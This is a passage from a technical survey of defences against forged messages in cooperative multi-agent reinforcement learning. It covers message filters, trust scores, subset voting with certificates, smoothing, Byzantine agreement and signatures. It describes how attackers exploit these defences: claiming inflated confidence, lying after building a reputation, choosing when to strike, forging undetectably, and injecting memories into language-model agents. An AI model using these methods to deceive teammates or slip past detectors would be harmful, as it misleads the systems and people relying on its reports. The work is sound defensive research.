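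In the second test, which used reinforcement learning, six agents had to cover a map, and one of them selfishly tried to cover as much as possible by itself. After 58 steps, a fully cooperative team had covered 70.4% of the open area with the filter on. With a naive selfish agent, coverage was 44.5% without the filter and 64.9% with it. An omniscient selfish agent reduced coverage to 56.5% despite the filter. Cooperative agents that didn't communicate covered 45.9%, so messages probably still helped under the omniscient attack.

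The filter uses only messages from the current step. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that it could also use past messages, or check whether a sender's actions fit the observations it reports.

### Claimed confidence and earned trust

Some newer methods estimate how much confidence a message deserves. Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *T2MAC*, have agents send evidence, a non-negative number $e^k$ for each of $K$ actions. (This is a different group from the one behind the certifiable defence.) The receiver converts each message into a belief $b^k$ for each action and an overall uncertainty $u$:

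$$b^k=\frac{e^k}{S},\qquad u=\frac KS,\qquad S=\sum_{k=1}^{K}(e^k+1).$$

It then combines two sources with Dempster's rule, which adds up the ways in which they can agree and rescales the result to remove their conflict $C$:

$$b^k=\frac{b_1^kb_2^k+b_1^ku_2+b_2^ku_1}{1-C},\qquad u=\frac{u_1u_2}{1-C}.$$

The more confident source dominates, which makes sense if both are honest. But suppose the receiver's evidence for north and south is (2, 0), which gives a belief of 0.5 in north and an uncertainty of 0.5. An attacker sends (0, 18), which gives a belief of 0.9 in south and an uncertainty of 0.1. The conflict is $0.5\times0.9=0.45$, and the combined belief is 0.82 in south and 0.09 in north. The attacker overrides the receiver's evidence by claiming to have more. "Trusted" in the method's full name refers to uncertainty about decisions, and the method does not protect against a sender that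 lies about its certainty. This weakness may have contributed to T2MAC's poor results under Ma and colleagues' attacks.

A receiver can instead base trust on a sender's record. *Confidence Boosts Trust-Based Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Robot Systems* (2025) assumes that each transmission from robot $j$ to robot $i$ comes with a score $\alpha_{ij}$ between 0 and 1, where values above one half suggest that it is legitimate. The receiver adds up the scores:

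$$\beta_{ij}(t)=\sum_{s=0}^{t}\Big(\alpha_{ij}(s)-\tfrac12\Big).$$

Single scores may be wrong, but random errors cancel out over time. A long record also lets a sender exploit its reputation. Suppose the receiver subtracts 0.5 from each score and adds the result to a running total. After 100 honest messages that score 0.6 each, the total is 10. If the sender then starts lying and each lie scores 0.4, the total returns to zero only after 100 lies.

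*BARD-MARL* (Murimi, 2026) looks for compromised agents in a network of traffic lights that communicate through a learned policy. It summarises how each light moves between types of situation and action, and how far its use of communication links departs from a default. An anomaly detector then ranks the lights by how unusual they are. In tests against two types of attack on a grid of 100 lights, 10 of them compromised, a randomly chosen compromised light had a 0.982 probability of ranking as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one.

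These results provide little evidence about forged messages, because the attacks corrupted the lights' observations or actions. An agent that behaves normally and lies only in its messages would be harder to detect. Murimi also ranks agents only after a full run and treats cutting the suspects' links as a separate problem. This separation is useful because even an accurate detector can flag an honest agent whose information the team needs.

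Similar ideas have been applied to teams of language models. He, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *To trust or not to trust*, score both individual messages and the agents that send them. *Dynamic Trust-Aware Sparse Communication Topology for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Consensus* (2026) has agents treat opinions from less trusted teammates only as possible counterexamples that still need checking. A receiver that has time to investigate can therefore check a doubtful message instead of repairing it or giving it less weight.

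### When a message contains news

All of these methods face the objection that the receiver can't check the new information that makes a message useful. Yu and colleagues use this argument against repair, because the receiver can't reconstruct new information if an attacker replaces the message that contained it. For the same reason, they argue that strictly accepting or rejecting each message is impractical, so ADMAC uses weights instead.

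Weights help when the evidence is partial. In the earlier search example, a report of an unsearched cell has a 15% chance of being forged, so the receiver can follow it but should still give some weight to its own observations. But if the receiver hasn't searched anywhere, all reports look equally good, and the estimator can do little more than weight them equally. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that ADMAC becomes less robust when messages are likely to contain unique information. Mitchell and colleagues address this by comparing senders with one another, but this works only where the senders' observations overlap.

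A receiver can also sometimes check part of a message. A scout might report an enemy that the receiver can't see along with a teammate that both can see. If the report gives the wrong position for the teammate, the receiver has reason to doubt the rest. This check is difficult with an ordinary learned message, whose numbers have no separate meanings. *Towards High Semantic Fidelity* (Song, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a format called Hyperdimensional Symbolic Messages that could make it easier. The format assigns a long random vector to each object, attribute and range of values, and combines these vectors into one message by fixed operations. A receiver can reverse the operations to look up, say, the position of a particular enemy. The format is meant to resist noise and be readable, not to detect false reports, and an attacker that understood it could report the shared teammate correctly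 and change only the enemy's position.

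## Voting over subsets of messages

If a filter lets a false message through, the receiver may act on it. Instead of filtering messages, a receiver can make the same decision many times, each time using a different small subset of them, and take the action chosen most often. If few enough messages are false, they can't determine the outcome, and the receiver doesn't need to identify them.

Sun and colleagues developed this idea into Ablated Message Ensemble (AME). In their threat model, the attacker can arbitrarily change any $C$ of an agent's $N-1$ incoming messages, where $C$ is less than half of $N-1$. The version published at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2023, *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Multi-Agent Communication*, has a slightly different title from the preprint, but its abstract states the same threat model and makes the same claims.

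### One policy, many subsets

AME trains a single base policy on a clean channel. At every step, the policy receives the agent's own history and $k$ messages drawn at random from the $N-1$ available. Any standard learning algorithm can train this policy.

At deployment, the agent runs this policy on every subset of $k$ messages. It then takes the action with the most votes if actions are discrete, or the median of each component if they are continuous, such as an acceleration with two components. With ten agents and $k=2$, the agent runs the network 36 times per decision. The vote works best when honest messages overlap enough for different subsets to lead to similar actions.

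### The counting argument

Call a subset touched if it contains at least one altered message, and untouched otherwise. An untouched subset draws all $k$ messages from the $N-1-C$ true ones, so the numbers of untouched and touched subsets are

$$U=\binom{N-1-C}{k},\qquad T=\binom{N-1}{k}-\binom{N-1-C}{k}.$$

An attacker can control at most the $T$ votes of the touched subsets, so any action with more than $T$ votes has at least one from an untouched subset. For that subset, the policy chose the action from true messages alone.

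With nine agents, each receives eight messages. If two are false and subsets have size $k=2$, there are $\binom82=28$ subsets, of which $\binom62=15$ contain no false messages and 13 contain at least one. Any action with at least 14 votes therefore has a vote from at least one subset without false messages. The receiver can check this at every step by counting votes, without knowing which messages are false, but it needs a correct upper limit on how many there are.

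The median requires a different condition, $U>\tfrac12\binom{N-1}{k}$, meaning untouched subsets must outnumber touched ones. If the median were larger than every value from an untouched subset, more than half of all values would lie below it, which is impossible for a median. By the same argument, it cannot be smaller than every untouched value. Each component of the action therefore stays within the range of values from untouched subsets.

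| False messages of 8 | Subset size $k$ | All subsets | Untouched | Touched | Median protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 8 | 6 | 2 | yes |
| 2 | 2 | 28 | 15 | 13 | yes |
| 2 | 3 | 56 | 20 | 36 | no |
| 3 | 1 | 8 | 5 | 3 | yes |
| 3 | 2 | 28 | 10 | 18 | no |

Larger subsets give the policy more information, but each false message then appears in a larger share of them. At $k=3$, at least one of two false messages appears in 36 of the 56 subsets, which is enough to move the median anywhere. With three false messages, only $k=1$ is small enough, so the base policy has to act on one message at a time. A subset size of 1 always satisfies the condition when fewer than half the messages are false, because each subset is a single message.

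### An honest subset can still be wrong

The certificate for discrete actions guarantees that some honest subset would have chosen the action, which need not be the best one. Take the case of 15 untouched and 13 touched subsets, and let north be the right direction. The attacker can give its 13 votes to whichever action suits it:

| Honest votes | Attacker's 13 votes | Result | At least 14 votes? |
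|---|---|---|---|
| 15 north | south | north wins, 15 to 13 | yes |
| 14 north, 1 south | south | tie, 14 to 14 | yes |
| 13 north, 2 south | south | south wins, 15 to 13 | yes |
| 12 north, 3 south | west | west wins, 13 to 12 | no |

In the third row, the attacker has chosen the action and the certificate still holds, because two honest subsets made the same mistake. In the fourth row, no honest subset supports the action, and the low vote count shows that the guarantee no longer applies. Sun and colleagues suggest training policies for several values of $k$ and switching between them when the top vote is too small. At one point they recommend switching to a larger $k$, but that also raises the number of votes needed, so it would help only if honest subsets with more messages agreed much more often.

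This guarantee on single actions leads to one on the whole return. If the winning action has enough votes at every step, each action under attack is one that the base policy could have taken after drawing an honest subset. The whole episode could therefore have happened on a clean channel, which gives

$$\min_{\text{attacked episodes}}J(\text{vote})\;\ge\;\min_{\text{clean episodes}}J(\text{base policy}).$$

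The right-hand side is the worst return that any sequence of honest subsets could produce, which may be far below the average. If two of the 28 honest subsets lead to a mistake, a random draw picks one of them about 7% of the time, but an attacker may be able to force the mistake at every step. The paper proposes estimating this worst return from training episodes. The estimate will usually be too high, because training will almost never produce an episode in which every draw leads to a mistake.

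For continuous actions, the median is guaranteed to lie within the range of the honest values. A drone that flies to the median of eight reported positions stays within the range of the honest ones, however far off three of the reports are. But an action between two safe actions isn't always safe. Suppose eight honest subsets produce a left turn around an obstacle, seven produce a right turn, and the attacker makes the 13 subsets containing tampered messages produce no turn. The median action is then to go straight, towards the obstacle.

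Sun and colleagues limit the resulting loss with a second bound. Let $V$ be the base policy's expected return from a state on a clean channel, and $\tilde V$ the expected return of the median under the worst attack. Then

$$\tilde V\;\ge\;V-\frac{\epsilon_R+\gamma V_{\max}\,\epsilon_P}{1-\gamma}.$$

Here $\epsilon_R$ is the largest difference in immediate reward between two actions in the honest range. $\epsilon_P$ is the largest total difference between two such actions' probabilities of leading to each next state. $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible return in absolute value.

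The bound on the return is rarely informative. With rewards between −1 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, returns lie between −100 and 100, so the largest possible loss is 200. If $\epsilon_R$ is zero and $\epsilon_P$ is only 0.02, the bound already allows a loss of 198. In a simulator without randomness, slightly different accelerations lead with certainty to different states, so $\epsilon_P$ is at its maximum of 2 however close those states are. In such cases, the range guarantee for each action is much more useful than the bound on the return.

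### False messages that stay in memory

The proof takes the agent's history as given and counts only the current messages. This is sound if the history contains only the agent's own observations and actions, as in the formal model. Many policies also retain past messages, so a false message can influence decisions long after it arrives.

An agent with a recurrent network might receive one false report at step 1 that its food is to the west. At step 10, all eight messages are true, but the policy runs on each of the 28 subsets with the same corrupted memory, and all 28 runs choose west. The vote count certifies this action because honest subsets chose it. However, the guarantee on the return no longer applies, because that memory never occurs in an episode without false messages.

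A simple list of messages can have the same problem. In Sun and colleagues' version of Food Collector, an agent reports to a teammate only when it sees food of that teammate's colour, and the receiver keeps the latest message from each sender. If the attacker controls the same two senders throughout, at most two entries in the list are false. But the threat model also allows it to alter a different two messages at each step. Each forgery then stays in the list until the same sender reports again, so all eight entries could be false after four steps. The certificate holds only if $C$ counts false entries in the list rather than messages altered at one step.

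Keeping a separate memory for each pair of senders could protect a recurrent policy. If two of the eight senders were captured, 15 of the 28 memories would never contain a false message. Training would also have to change, because AME draws a new subset at every step, while each memory would hold messages from the same two senders throughout an episode.

Language-model agents that store text between sessions face a similar threat. *SMSR* (2026) describes a defence that collects answers from subsets of the stored memories and takes a vote. In a test with 15 scenarios and one injected memory, the attack succeeded 93.3% of the time when only identically worded answers counted as agreeing, because the injected claim produced the same wording each time while honest answers varied and split their votes. Counting the same five answers by their verdict cut the success rate to 13.3%, though it averaged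 37.8% over 450 runs. AME has the same weakness when several actions are equally good, because honest subsets can split their votes among those actions.

### Food Collector and inventory management

Sun and colleagues tested AME on tasks with fixed message formats. Food Collector has nine agents and lasts 200 steps, with a penalty of half a point per step for uneaten food and one point for touching poison. In the inventory task, ten distributors stock three products for 300 buyers over 50 steps. Each distributor sees only its own customers' orders and shares them with the others so that all can estimate overall demand. The penalty grows with the mismatch between stock and demand.

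In each test, the attackers targeted one victim, and the experiment measured that victim's own reward. Adaptive attackers learned by trial and error to minimise this reward. Simpler attackers sent random extreme values in Food Collector or rearranged the reported demand in the inventory task. AME used $k=2$, the largest value that protects the median against two false messages in either team.

With one or two attackers, AME's reward was similar to its reward without an attack. With three, more than the guarantee covers at $k=2$, it still earned more than agents without a defence and agents with adversarial training, both of which lost much of their reward. The results were similar when the agents learned with QMIX. The paper presents the rewards, averaged over five training runs, as graphs without exact values, so we can't reliably calculate how much of the benefit of communication AME retained.

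The results are stronger evidence for continuous actions than for discrete ones. Choosing $k$ correctly is enough to keep each continuous action within the range of actions produced from untampered messages. For discrete actions, the guarantee also depends on the vote count at each step, and Sun and colleagues don't report how often that count was high enough. They argue that the worst case is uncommon because subsets containing tampered messages seldom all vote for the same harmful action.

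A further test supports this explanation. Nine agents each saw small patches of a handwritten digit and exchanged learned messages to identify it. AME still performed well when the attacker replaced six of the eight messages with random ones. Only one of the 28 subsets was then untouched, so the counting argument did not apply. The random messages did not favor any one answer, so the votes they influenced probably scattered.

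In the main tasks, each agent collects its own food or manages its own stock, and its actions don't affect the others. The tests therefore don't show how AME performs when agents must act together. The attacks in the inventory task were also limited, because they all kept the reported total correct. An attacker could report demand of (18, 8, 4) as (4, 8, 18), but couldn't change the total of 30. Much larger lies would probably hurt the undefended agents more than AME, so this comparison may understate AME's advantage.

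A larger $k$ improved performance on a clean channel and reduced it under attack, as the theory predicts. The guarantee no longer holds when $k$ is above 2, but the method still did better under attack than the two rival methods.

### When too many messages are false

The guarantee depends on the limit $C$, and some threat models allow more false messages than that. Yu and colleagues, who used AME as one of the baselines for ADMAC, alter each message with a fixed probability. At a probability of 0.3, more than two of eight messages are false in about 45% of steps, and the guarantee for $k=2$ doesn't hold in those steps. Exceeding the limit could also be one reason AME helped T2MAC so little in Ma and colleagues' tests. Another could be that T2MAC's messages overlap too little for a useful vote.

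Voting lowers accuracy when most of the information is false. *The Consensus Trap* (2026) tests teams of language models in which most models are corrupted. In one such test, increasing the number of votes from 1 to 40 lowered the average accuracy of majority voting. If each vote is more likely to be wrong than right, extra votes make a wrong result more likely.

Within the limit, an attacker gains nothing by choosing which messages to alter, because the counting argument holds for any $C$ messages. It can still gain by choosing when to attack. Standen and colleagues' methods for selecting the victim, the messages and the moment improved attacks on two communication methods in half of the thirty scenarios tested. The best moment to attack AME would be when honest subsets disagree, because the attacker then needs few honest votes in addition to its own.

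### The cost of sampling fewer subsets

The number of subsets grows quickly. With 30 agents and three false messages, the largest safe subset size is 5, which gives 118,755 subsets. An agent can save time by running the policy on only $D$ of them, drawn at random, but touched subsets might then form a majority of the sample. Under the formula that Sun and colleagues derive for continuous actions, the chance that untouched subsets form a majority at a given step, with 15 untouched and 13 touched, is:

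| Subsets sampled, $D$ | Chance of an untouched majority |
|---|---|
| 1 | 54% |
| 2 | 28% |
| 5 | 57% |
| 15 | 66% |
| 25 | 86% |
| 26 | 72% |
| 27 or 28 | 100% |

The paper states that the probability rises with $D$, but it is lower for each even $D$ than for the odd values on either side, because an even sample can split equally. The number sampled should therefore be odd.

These probabilities apply to a single step. Even with 25 of the 28 subsets, the chance of an untouched majority at all 200 steps of Food Collector is about one in ten trillion if each step draws a new sample. Sampling therefore reintroduces a problem that Sun and colleagues criticise in an earlier defence for image classifiers, whose guarantee would weaken in the same way over a sequence of decisions.

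In Food Collector with two attackers, AME's performance fell as $D$ decreased, but much less than its guarantee did. Even with $D=1$, it earned a much higher reward than undefended agents. With only one subset, there is no vote. The agent acts on two random messages, which are both true in 54% of steps, and draws two again at the next step. Part of AME's robustness therefore seems to come from limiting the base policy's exposure to false messages, and voting adds to it.

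Detecting attackers before the vote would allow larger subsets. Sun and colleagues run a policy with $k=1$ on each message separately and measure how far each resulting action is from the median action. Over 20 episodes with two captured agents and six honest ones, messages from the captured agents led to larger deviations. In the team of 30, removing one of the three false messages would raise the largest safe $k$ from 5 to 8. But there would then be 3.1 million subsets, more than before, so the agent would have to sample subsets, and removing an honest message by mistake would leave the guarantee weaker than expected.

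### Smoothing with random noise

Randomized smoothing also uses a vote, but over noisy copies of the agent's input instead of subsets of messages. The agent makes many copies, adds random noise to each, runs the policy on them, and takes the most common action. A small change to the input can shift the vote only slightly, because most of the noisy copies could have come from either the original or the changed input.

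*Enhancing Robustness of LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems through Randomized Smoothing* (2025) applies this to information that language-model agents exchange about their states. The largest change it certifies is

$$r=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the Gaussian noise, $p_A$ a lower bound on the top choice's share of the vote, $p_B$ an upper bound on the runner-up's share, and $\Phi^{-1}$ the inverse of the normal distribution function. With shares of 90% and 10% and a noise level of one metre, the decision can't change as long as the input moves by less than 1.28 metres. To cover a false position 100 metres away with the same vote shares, the noise would need a standard deviation of 78 metres, which would make most true positions useless as well.

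Smoothing protects against small changes to any number of messages, while AME protects against changes of any size to a few messages. *Robust Multi-agent Communication via Multi-view Message Certification* (2023) criticizes the assumption that an attacker can reach only a limited number of channels. Its method, CroMAC, guarantees lower bounds when messages are perturbed. But a useful guarantee that covers every channel has to assume a limit on the size of the changes.

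*Certified Policy Smoothing for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Mu, Ruan and colleagues, 2023) extended smoothing to teams. Each certificate based on sampled noise has a small chance of being wrong, and the chance of at least one error grows with the number of agents. With four agents and an independent 5% chance of error for each, it is 19%. Mu and colleagues therefore control the false discovery rate, the expected share of issued certificates that are wrong, and take into account how much each agent matters to the team. Because a change in one agent's action may hardly affect the team's reward, they then use a tree search to find a lower bound on that reward.

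In tests on QMIX and VDN teams of two and four agents, the method's reported bounds were much tighter than those of earlier certificates for reinforcement learning. The method certifies the whole team's reward, which AME's tests on a single victim did not cover.

### Agreement among receivers

AME protects each receiver separately and doesn't ensure that different receivers make compatible decisions. The Byzantine generals problem, a standard problem in distributed computing, is about getting recipients to agree. A commander sends an order to several lieutenants, and the commander or any lieutenant may be a traitor. The loyal lieutenants must all carry out the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order the commander sent.

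With a commander and two lieutenants, one of the three a traitor, unsigned messages cannot guarantee that loyal lieutenants act alike and also obey a loyal commander. Suppose lieutenant 1 hears "attack" from the commander, while lieutenant 2 claims to have heard "retreat". If lieutenant 2 is lying, the commander is loyal and lieutenant 1 must attack. If the commander instead sent each of them a different order, lieutenant 1 has received the same messages and so still attacks. By the same reasoning, lieutenant 2 must obey the order to retreat, so two loyal lieutenants do different things. With a third lieutenant, they can exchange reports and follow the majority. In general, agreement without signatures requires that more than two thirds of the participants are honest. If signatures prevent lieutenants from misquoting the commander, agreement is possible with any number of traitors.

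AME can tolerate more dishonest senders than Byzantine agreement can, because it doesn't require the agents to agree. In a team of nine, agreement without signatures is possible with at most two dishonest agents, while AME with $k=1$ can protect each receiver against three. The lack of agreement matters when the safety of one agent's action depends on what the others do. Suppose two cars approach a junction, and in each car a few honest subsets favor going. A Byzantine sender can add its votes to theirs in both cars, so that both drive on and collide even though each car's action has the support of an honest subset.

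If the cars first agreed on a common set of reports, they could use a fixed priority rule to let only one car go. Reaching that agreement takes extra rounds of messages before each decision. Relayed copies can also help during learning. In *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents use information relayed over two links to decide which messages are reliable.

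## Messages that nothing else can confirm

Filters, reliability weights and votes all check a message against other information the receiver has. The most useful messages report something that neither the receiver nor any other teammate has seen, so these methods have the least to check them against.

### Why no test at the receiver can help

The value of a message is how much it raises the receiver's return. If two teammates report the same fact over a clean channel, the second report adds nothing. It helps only when the other is lost, delayed or corrupted, so a team that trains on a perfect channel has no reason to keep sending both.

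A defence that runs at the receiver can use the message $m$ and the evidence $e$, which consists of the other messages and the receiver's own history. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the message is forged are

$$\frac{P(\text{forged}\mid m,e)}{P(\text{honest}\mid m,e)}=\frac{P(m,e\mid\text{forged})}{P(m,e\mid\text{honest})}\cdot\frac{P(\text{forged})}{P(\text{honest})}.$$

If forged and honest messages are equally likely to appear alongside the same evidence, the first fraction on the right is 1, and reading the message doesn't change the odds. A larger network or more training can't help, because any filter, weight or vote is a function of $m$ and $e$ and so treats the forged message as it would treat an honest one.

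The limit doesn't apply to an attacker that makes detectable mistakes, like the one in the earlier search example that named cells at random.

### A single scout

Suppose a target is on the left or the right with equal probability, and one scout can see it. The receiver earns 1 for going to the correct side, 0 for going to the wrong side and 0.7 for waiting. Without a report, the receiver should wait. A report that is certain to be true raises the receiver's return from 0.7 to 1, so the report is worth 0.3.

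If an attacker flips the report with probability $p$, following it pays $1-p$, which is better than waiting only when $p$ is below 0.3. The receiver can't learn $p$ from the reports themselves, because half of them name the left side whatever $p$ is. Let the receiver follow the report with probability $f$ and wait otherwise. Its return is

$$0.7+0.3f\ \text{ on a clean channel},\qquad 0.7-0.7f\ \text{ if every report is flipped}.$$

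The receiver therefore loses 0.07 under full attack for every 0.03 it gains on a clean channel, and no other rule gives a smaller loss for the same gain.

*Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) studies the same problem for attackers that change an agent's observations. It measures how detectable an attack is, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distributions of the victim's observations with and without the attack. At a divergence of zero, even the best statistical test does no better than guessing.

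In their example, the environment starts in one of two states, with probabilities 1/3 and 2/3. An attacker that always shows the victim the wrong state reduces the victim's expected return from 1 to 0, but it also swaps the two frequencies, which the victim could notice over many episodes. If the attacker instead misreports the rarer state every time and the more common one half the time, the frequencies stay the same. This attack is undetectable, but the victim's expected return is then 1/6. The scout's attacker doesn't face this trade-off, because both sides are equally likely and it can flip every report without changing the frequencies.

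An attack with a small divergence is detectable in principle, but detecting it can take a long time. For a test to have a 5% false-alarm rate and a 5% missed-detection rate, the total divergence must be at least 2.65 nats. If each independent episode contributes 0.01 nats, the victim needs at least 265 episodes.

### How much overlap is enough

More scouts help if they can see the same target. The table gives the receiver's return when at most one scout is a forger, and that forger always lies:

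| Scouts | Receiver's rule | No forger | One forger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | follow the report | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | wait | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 2 | follow if they agree, otherwise wait | 1 | 0.7 |
| 3 | follow the majority | 1 | 1 |

Two scouts are enough to detect the lie, but the receiver can't tell which is lying. With three, the two honest reports agree, so the majority is always right.

This depends on there being at most one forger. If an attacker instead flips each of the three reports independently with probability $p$, the majority in a two-to-one split is right with probability $1-p$, the same as a single report. Three matching reports are worth following as long as $p$ is below about 0.43. In this case, the extra scouts raise the tolerable forgery rate but don't remove the limit on it.

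Control engineers have proved an exact version of this condition, which *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (2015) gives for linear systems without noise. An estimator can recover the exact state despite $k$ forged sensors if and only if the state remains observable (the readings over time determine it) after any $2k$ sensors are removed.

The two-scout case shows why the number is $2k$. If one scout reports "left" and the other reports "right", the target could be on the left with the second scout lying, or on the right with the first lying. Removing both scouts leaves nobody who can see the target, so the condition fails for $k=1$. With three scouts, removing any two still leaves one who can. It follows that no method can correctly reconstruct the state once half or more of the sensors are under attack, as *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse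 Sensor Noise/Attacks* (2013) points out.

A similar condition applies in distributed optimisation, where each agent has its own cost function and the group looks for the point that minimises the total. According to *A Survey on Fault-tolerance in Distributed Optimization and Machine Learning* (2021), a group of $n$ agents can find the exact answer despite $f$ Byzantine agents only if any $n-2f$ honest agents would reach the same answer by themselves. *Approximate Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Distributed Optimization* (2021) proves that the less closely the honest agents agree, the less accurate the answer that can be guaranteed.

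These theorems are about guaranteed answers, but a team that maximizes expected return can use much weaker overlap. Suppose the receiver has its own hint about the target, and the hint is right 60% of the time. The hint is useless by itself, because waiting has a higher expected return than acting on it. But if the attacker flips reports without knowing the hint, a report that agrees with the hint is worth acting on at forgery rates of up to 39%, compared with 30% when the receiver has no hint.

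*Adversarial Attacks on Multi-Agent Communication* studied agents that share the internal representations of their neural networks, and found that a forged message did less harm as the number of honest agents grew. Extra teammates help in this way only if they can observe what the message reports. For example, a team of 20 with one scout is as vulnerable to a false report from that scout as a team of two.

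### ADMAC against Ablated Message Ensemble

Yu and colleagues compared ADMAC, which weights each message by its estimated reliability, with Ablated Message Ensemble (AME), which takes a vote over subsets of messages. Teams using AME performed badly even without an attack. Yu and colleagues attribute this to acting on a consensus, which prevents agents from using "exclusive information" that only one teammate has.

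The voting arithmetic supports this explanation. With $N-1$ incoming messages and subsets of size $k$, each message appears in a fraction $k/(N-1)$ of the subsets. A single message can decide the majority vote only if $k>(N-1)/2$, but AME's guarantee for the median against even one forgery requires $k<(N-1)/2$. No subset size meets both conditions, because any size that lets one honest message decide the vote also lets a forged one do so.

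Suppose one of eight senders has seen the target and the other seven have nothing to report. With $k=1$, seven votes go to waiting and one to the target. The guarantee holds, but the receiver gets no benefit from the scout. (If the uninformed votes scatter over many actions, a single informed vote can still win, but so can a forger's.)

AME also loses more information than the limit requires. Suppose one of the eight senders is a forger that can see the target. If the receiver ignores senders with nothing to report, it needs three senders that can see the target, including the forger, to get the right answer. It needs six in a plain vote, which counts every uninformed sender as a vote for waiting.

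The results also fit the weakness that Yu and colleagues concede in ADMAC when messages carry unique information. The reliability estimator had a recall of 0.90 and a precision of 0.86 in Food Collector, but only 0.79 and 0.76 in Treasure Hunt. In Treasure Hunt, each agent alone can see its own treasure but can't collect it, so it has to guide the others there. There were only three tasks, and they differ in other ways, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

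The comparison put AME at a disadvantage in another respect. All three tasks had five agents, so each agent received four messages. With four messages, AME can guarantee protection for the median against only one forgery, and only with $k=1$. At $k=2$, half of the six subsets contain any given message, so one forgery can already tie the vote. Yu and colleagues don't report which $k$ they used. They also altered each message at random, which often exceeded the limit of one:

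| Attack rate | Steps with two or more of four messages altered | Chance that 16 steps include no such step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5% | 42% |
| 0.2 | 18% | 4% |
| 0.3 | 35% | 0.1% |

Information that only one agent has is also more common in small teams. In Yu and colleagues' Food Collector, an agent sees everything within 0.2 of itself on a $1\times1$ field, or about an eighth of the area. If four teammates are placed at random and at least one can see a given piece of food, there is about an 80% chance that only one can. With eight teammates, the chance falls to about 60%.

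Sun and colleagues, who developed AME, ran their tests in conditions that suit voting. The teams were larger. In the inventory task, a median also works well because buyers choose distributors at random, so every report estimates the same overall demand from a small sample.

### What a fair test would vary

A fair test would keep team size fixed and vary how many agents can see each fact, from one to all. It would separately vary how many messages are forged, using both a fixed count and a random rate. AME would use the best $k$ for each setting, and each defence would face an attacker trained against it.

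The test would also need agents trained without messages. Yu and colleagues judged how important communication was in each task by how much Gaussian noise lowered TarMAC's performance, so it isn't clear whether messages helped AME's agents.

With a single witness, ADMAC should do better than AME on a clean channel, but an attacker that knows what the receiver has seen should be able to fool ADMAC. When most agents are witnesses, AME should resist an attacker that has learned to evade ADMAC's estimator better than ADMAC does. Neither group's results show how many witnesses AME needs to outperform ADMAC.

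### Later evidence and second opinions

One objection to the limit is that it treats each message as a single event. A receiver that goes left and finds nothing knows that the report was false. Suppose there is a 40% chance that the scout is a forger that always lies. For one decision, following the report pays 0.6 on average, less than waiting. For two decisions, the receiver can follow the first report, then follow the second if the first was true and wait if it was false. This earns

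$$0.6+(0.6\times1+0.4\times0.7)=1.48,$$

compared with 1.4 for waiting twice. A bad bet on one decision can therefore be a good one as a test of the sender.

Checking messages against later outcomes works only if the receiver learns the outcomes and can tolerate a mistake. A car that trusts a false "all clear" can crash before it learns the message was false. Franzmeyer and colleagues note that sparse or delayed rewards make it harder to detect an attacker before it does serious damage. An attacker can also send true messages until a high-stakes decision comes up, then lie.

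The receiver can also ask a second agent. Suppose an attacker independently flips each report with probability 0.2. Following one report gives an average reward of 0.8. Asking a second scout and acting only when the two agree raises the average to 0.864, so asking is worthwhile if it reduces the reward by less than 0.064. The receiver gets overlapping reports only when it needs them, which uses fewer resources than having every agent confirm every message. This works only if a second agent can see the target and the same attacker doesn't control both agents.

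### What signatures can and cannot add

Authentication lets the receiver check for tampering without relying on what its teammates can see. The sender attaches a short code, called a tag or signature, to each message, and the receiver discards any message whose code doesn't match. An attacker on the channel can still block messages but can no longer replace them with false ones that the receiver would accept.

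In effect, authentication turns tampering into loss. In the scout example, the receiver follows every report that passes the check and waits when one fails, which earns

$$(1-p)+0.7p=1-0.3p.$$

With authentication, the receiver earns 0.91 at a tampering rate of 30%, compared with 0.7 without it. Even if the attacker alters every report, the receiver still earns 0.7 with authentication.

Voting also depends on authentication. If an attacker on the channel could forge messages from any sender, it could write all three scouts' reports and control the vote. If each scout has its own key, the attacker has to capture two of the three to control the majority. A signed timestamp also lets the receiver reject messages that an attacker has recorded and replayed.

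Adding a typical 128-bit tag to a 16-bit learned message, the length HetNet uses, makes it nine times as long. The check also fails if even one bit is flipped. At a bit-error rate of 2%, only about 5% of these 144-bit packets would arrive intact. The sender would therefore need an error-correcting code around the whole packet, even if the agents had learned messages that tolerate a few wrong bits.

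None of this helps against a captured sender, because it holds valid keys. In the scout example, $p$ becomes the probability that the scout itself is lying, and the receiver is again better off waiting if $p$ is above 0.3.

Franzmeyer and colleagues conclude that software defences may not be enough and that systems may need hardware protection. For example, a scout's camera could sign each image inside its own chip. An attacker that took over the scout's software could then withhold images but not forge them, though it could still place a decoy in front of the camera. The signature would cover only the image, so a hacked scout could still compute a false message from a genuine image. To benefit from the signature, the receiver would need the image itself, which is far larger than a learned message.

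## Faults while the agents are still learning

Most of the teams described so far trained in a simulator, where one algorithm had access to every agent's observations and rewards. Agents in a power grid or a sensor network may instead have to learn on site, each seeing only its own reward and exchanging value estimates with its neighbours. A fault in that exchange changes what the agents learn, so they keep the wrong policy after the channel recovers.

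### Averaging critics over a network

Suppose each agent has a private reward and the goal is to maximize the average across the team. *A Review of Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes an early method called QD-learning, which gives each agent a table of action values and moves its entries towards those in neighbouring agents' tables. Each table needs an entry for every joint action, so it grows exponentially with the number of agents.

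Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Fully Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Networked Agents*, replace the table with a critic that has a list of parameters $\omega^i$. (This is a different group from the one behind Temporal Message Control.) Every agent can see the state and the joint action, but only its own reward. At each step, it makes a learning update and then a consensus update:

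$$\tilde\omega^i_t=\omega^i_t+\beta_t\,\delta^i_t\,\nabla_\omega Q(s_t,a_t;\omega^i_t),\qquad \omega^i_{t+1}=\sum_j c_t(i,j)\,\tilde\omega^j_t .$$

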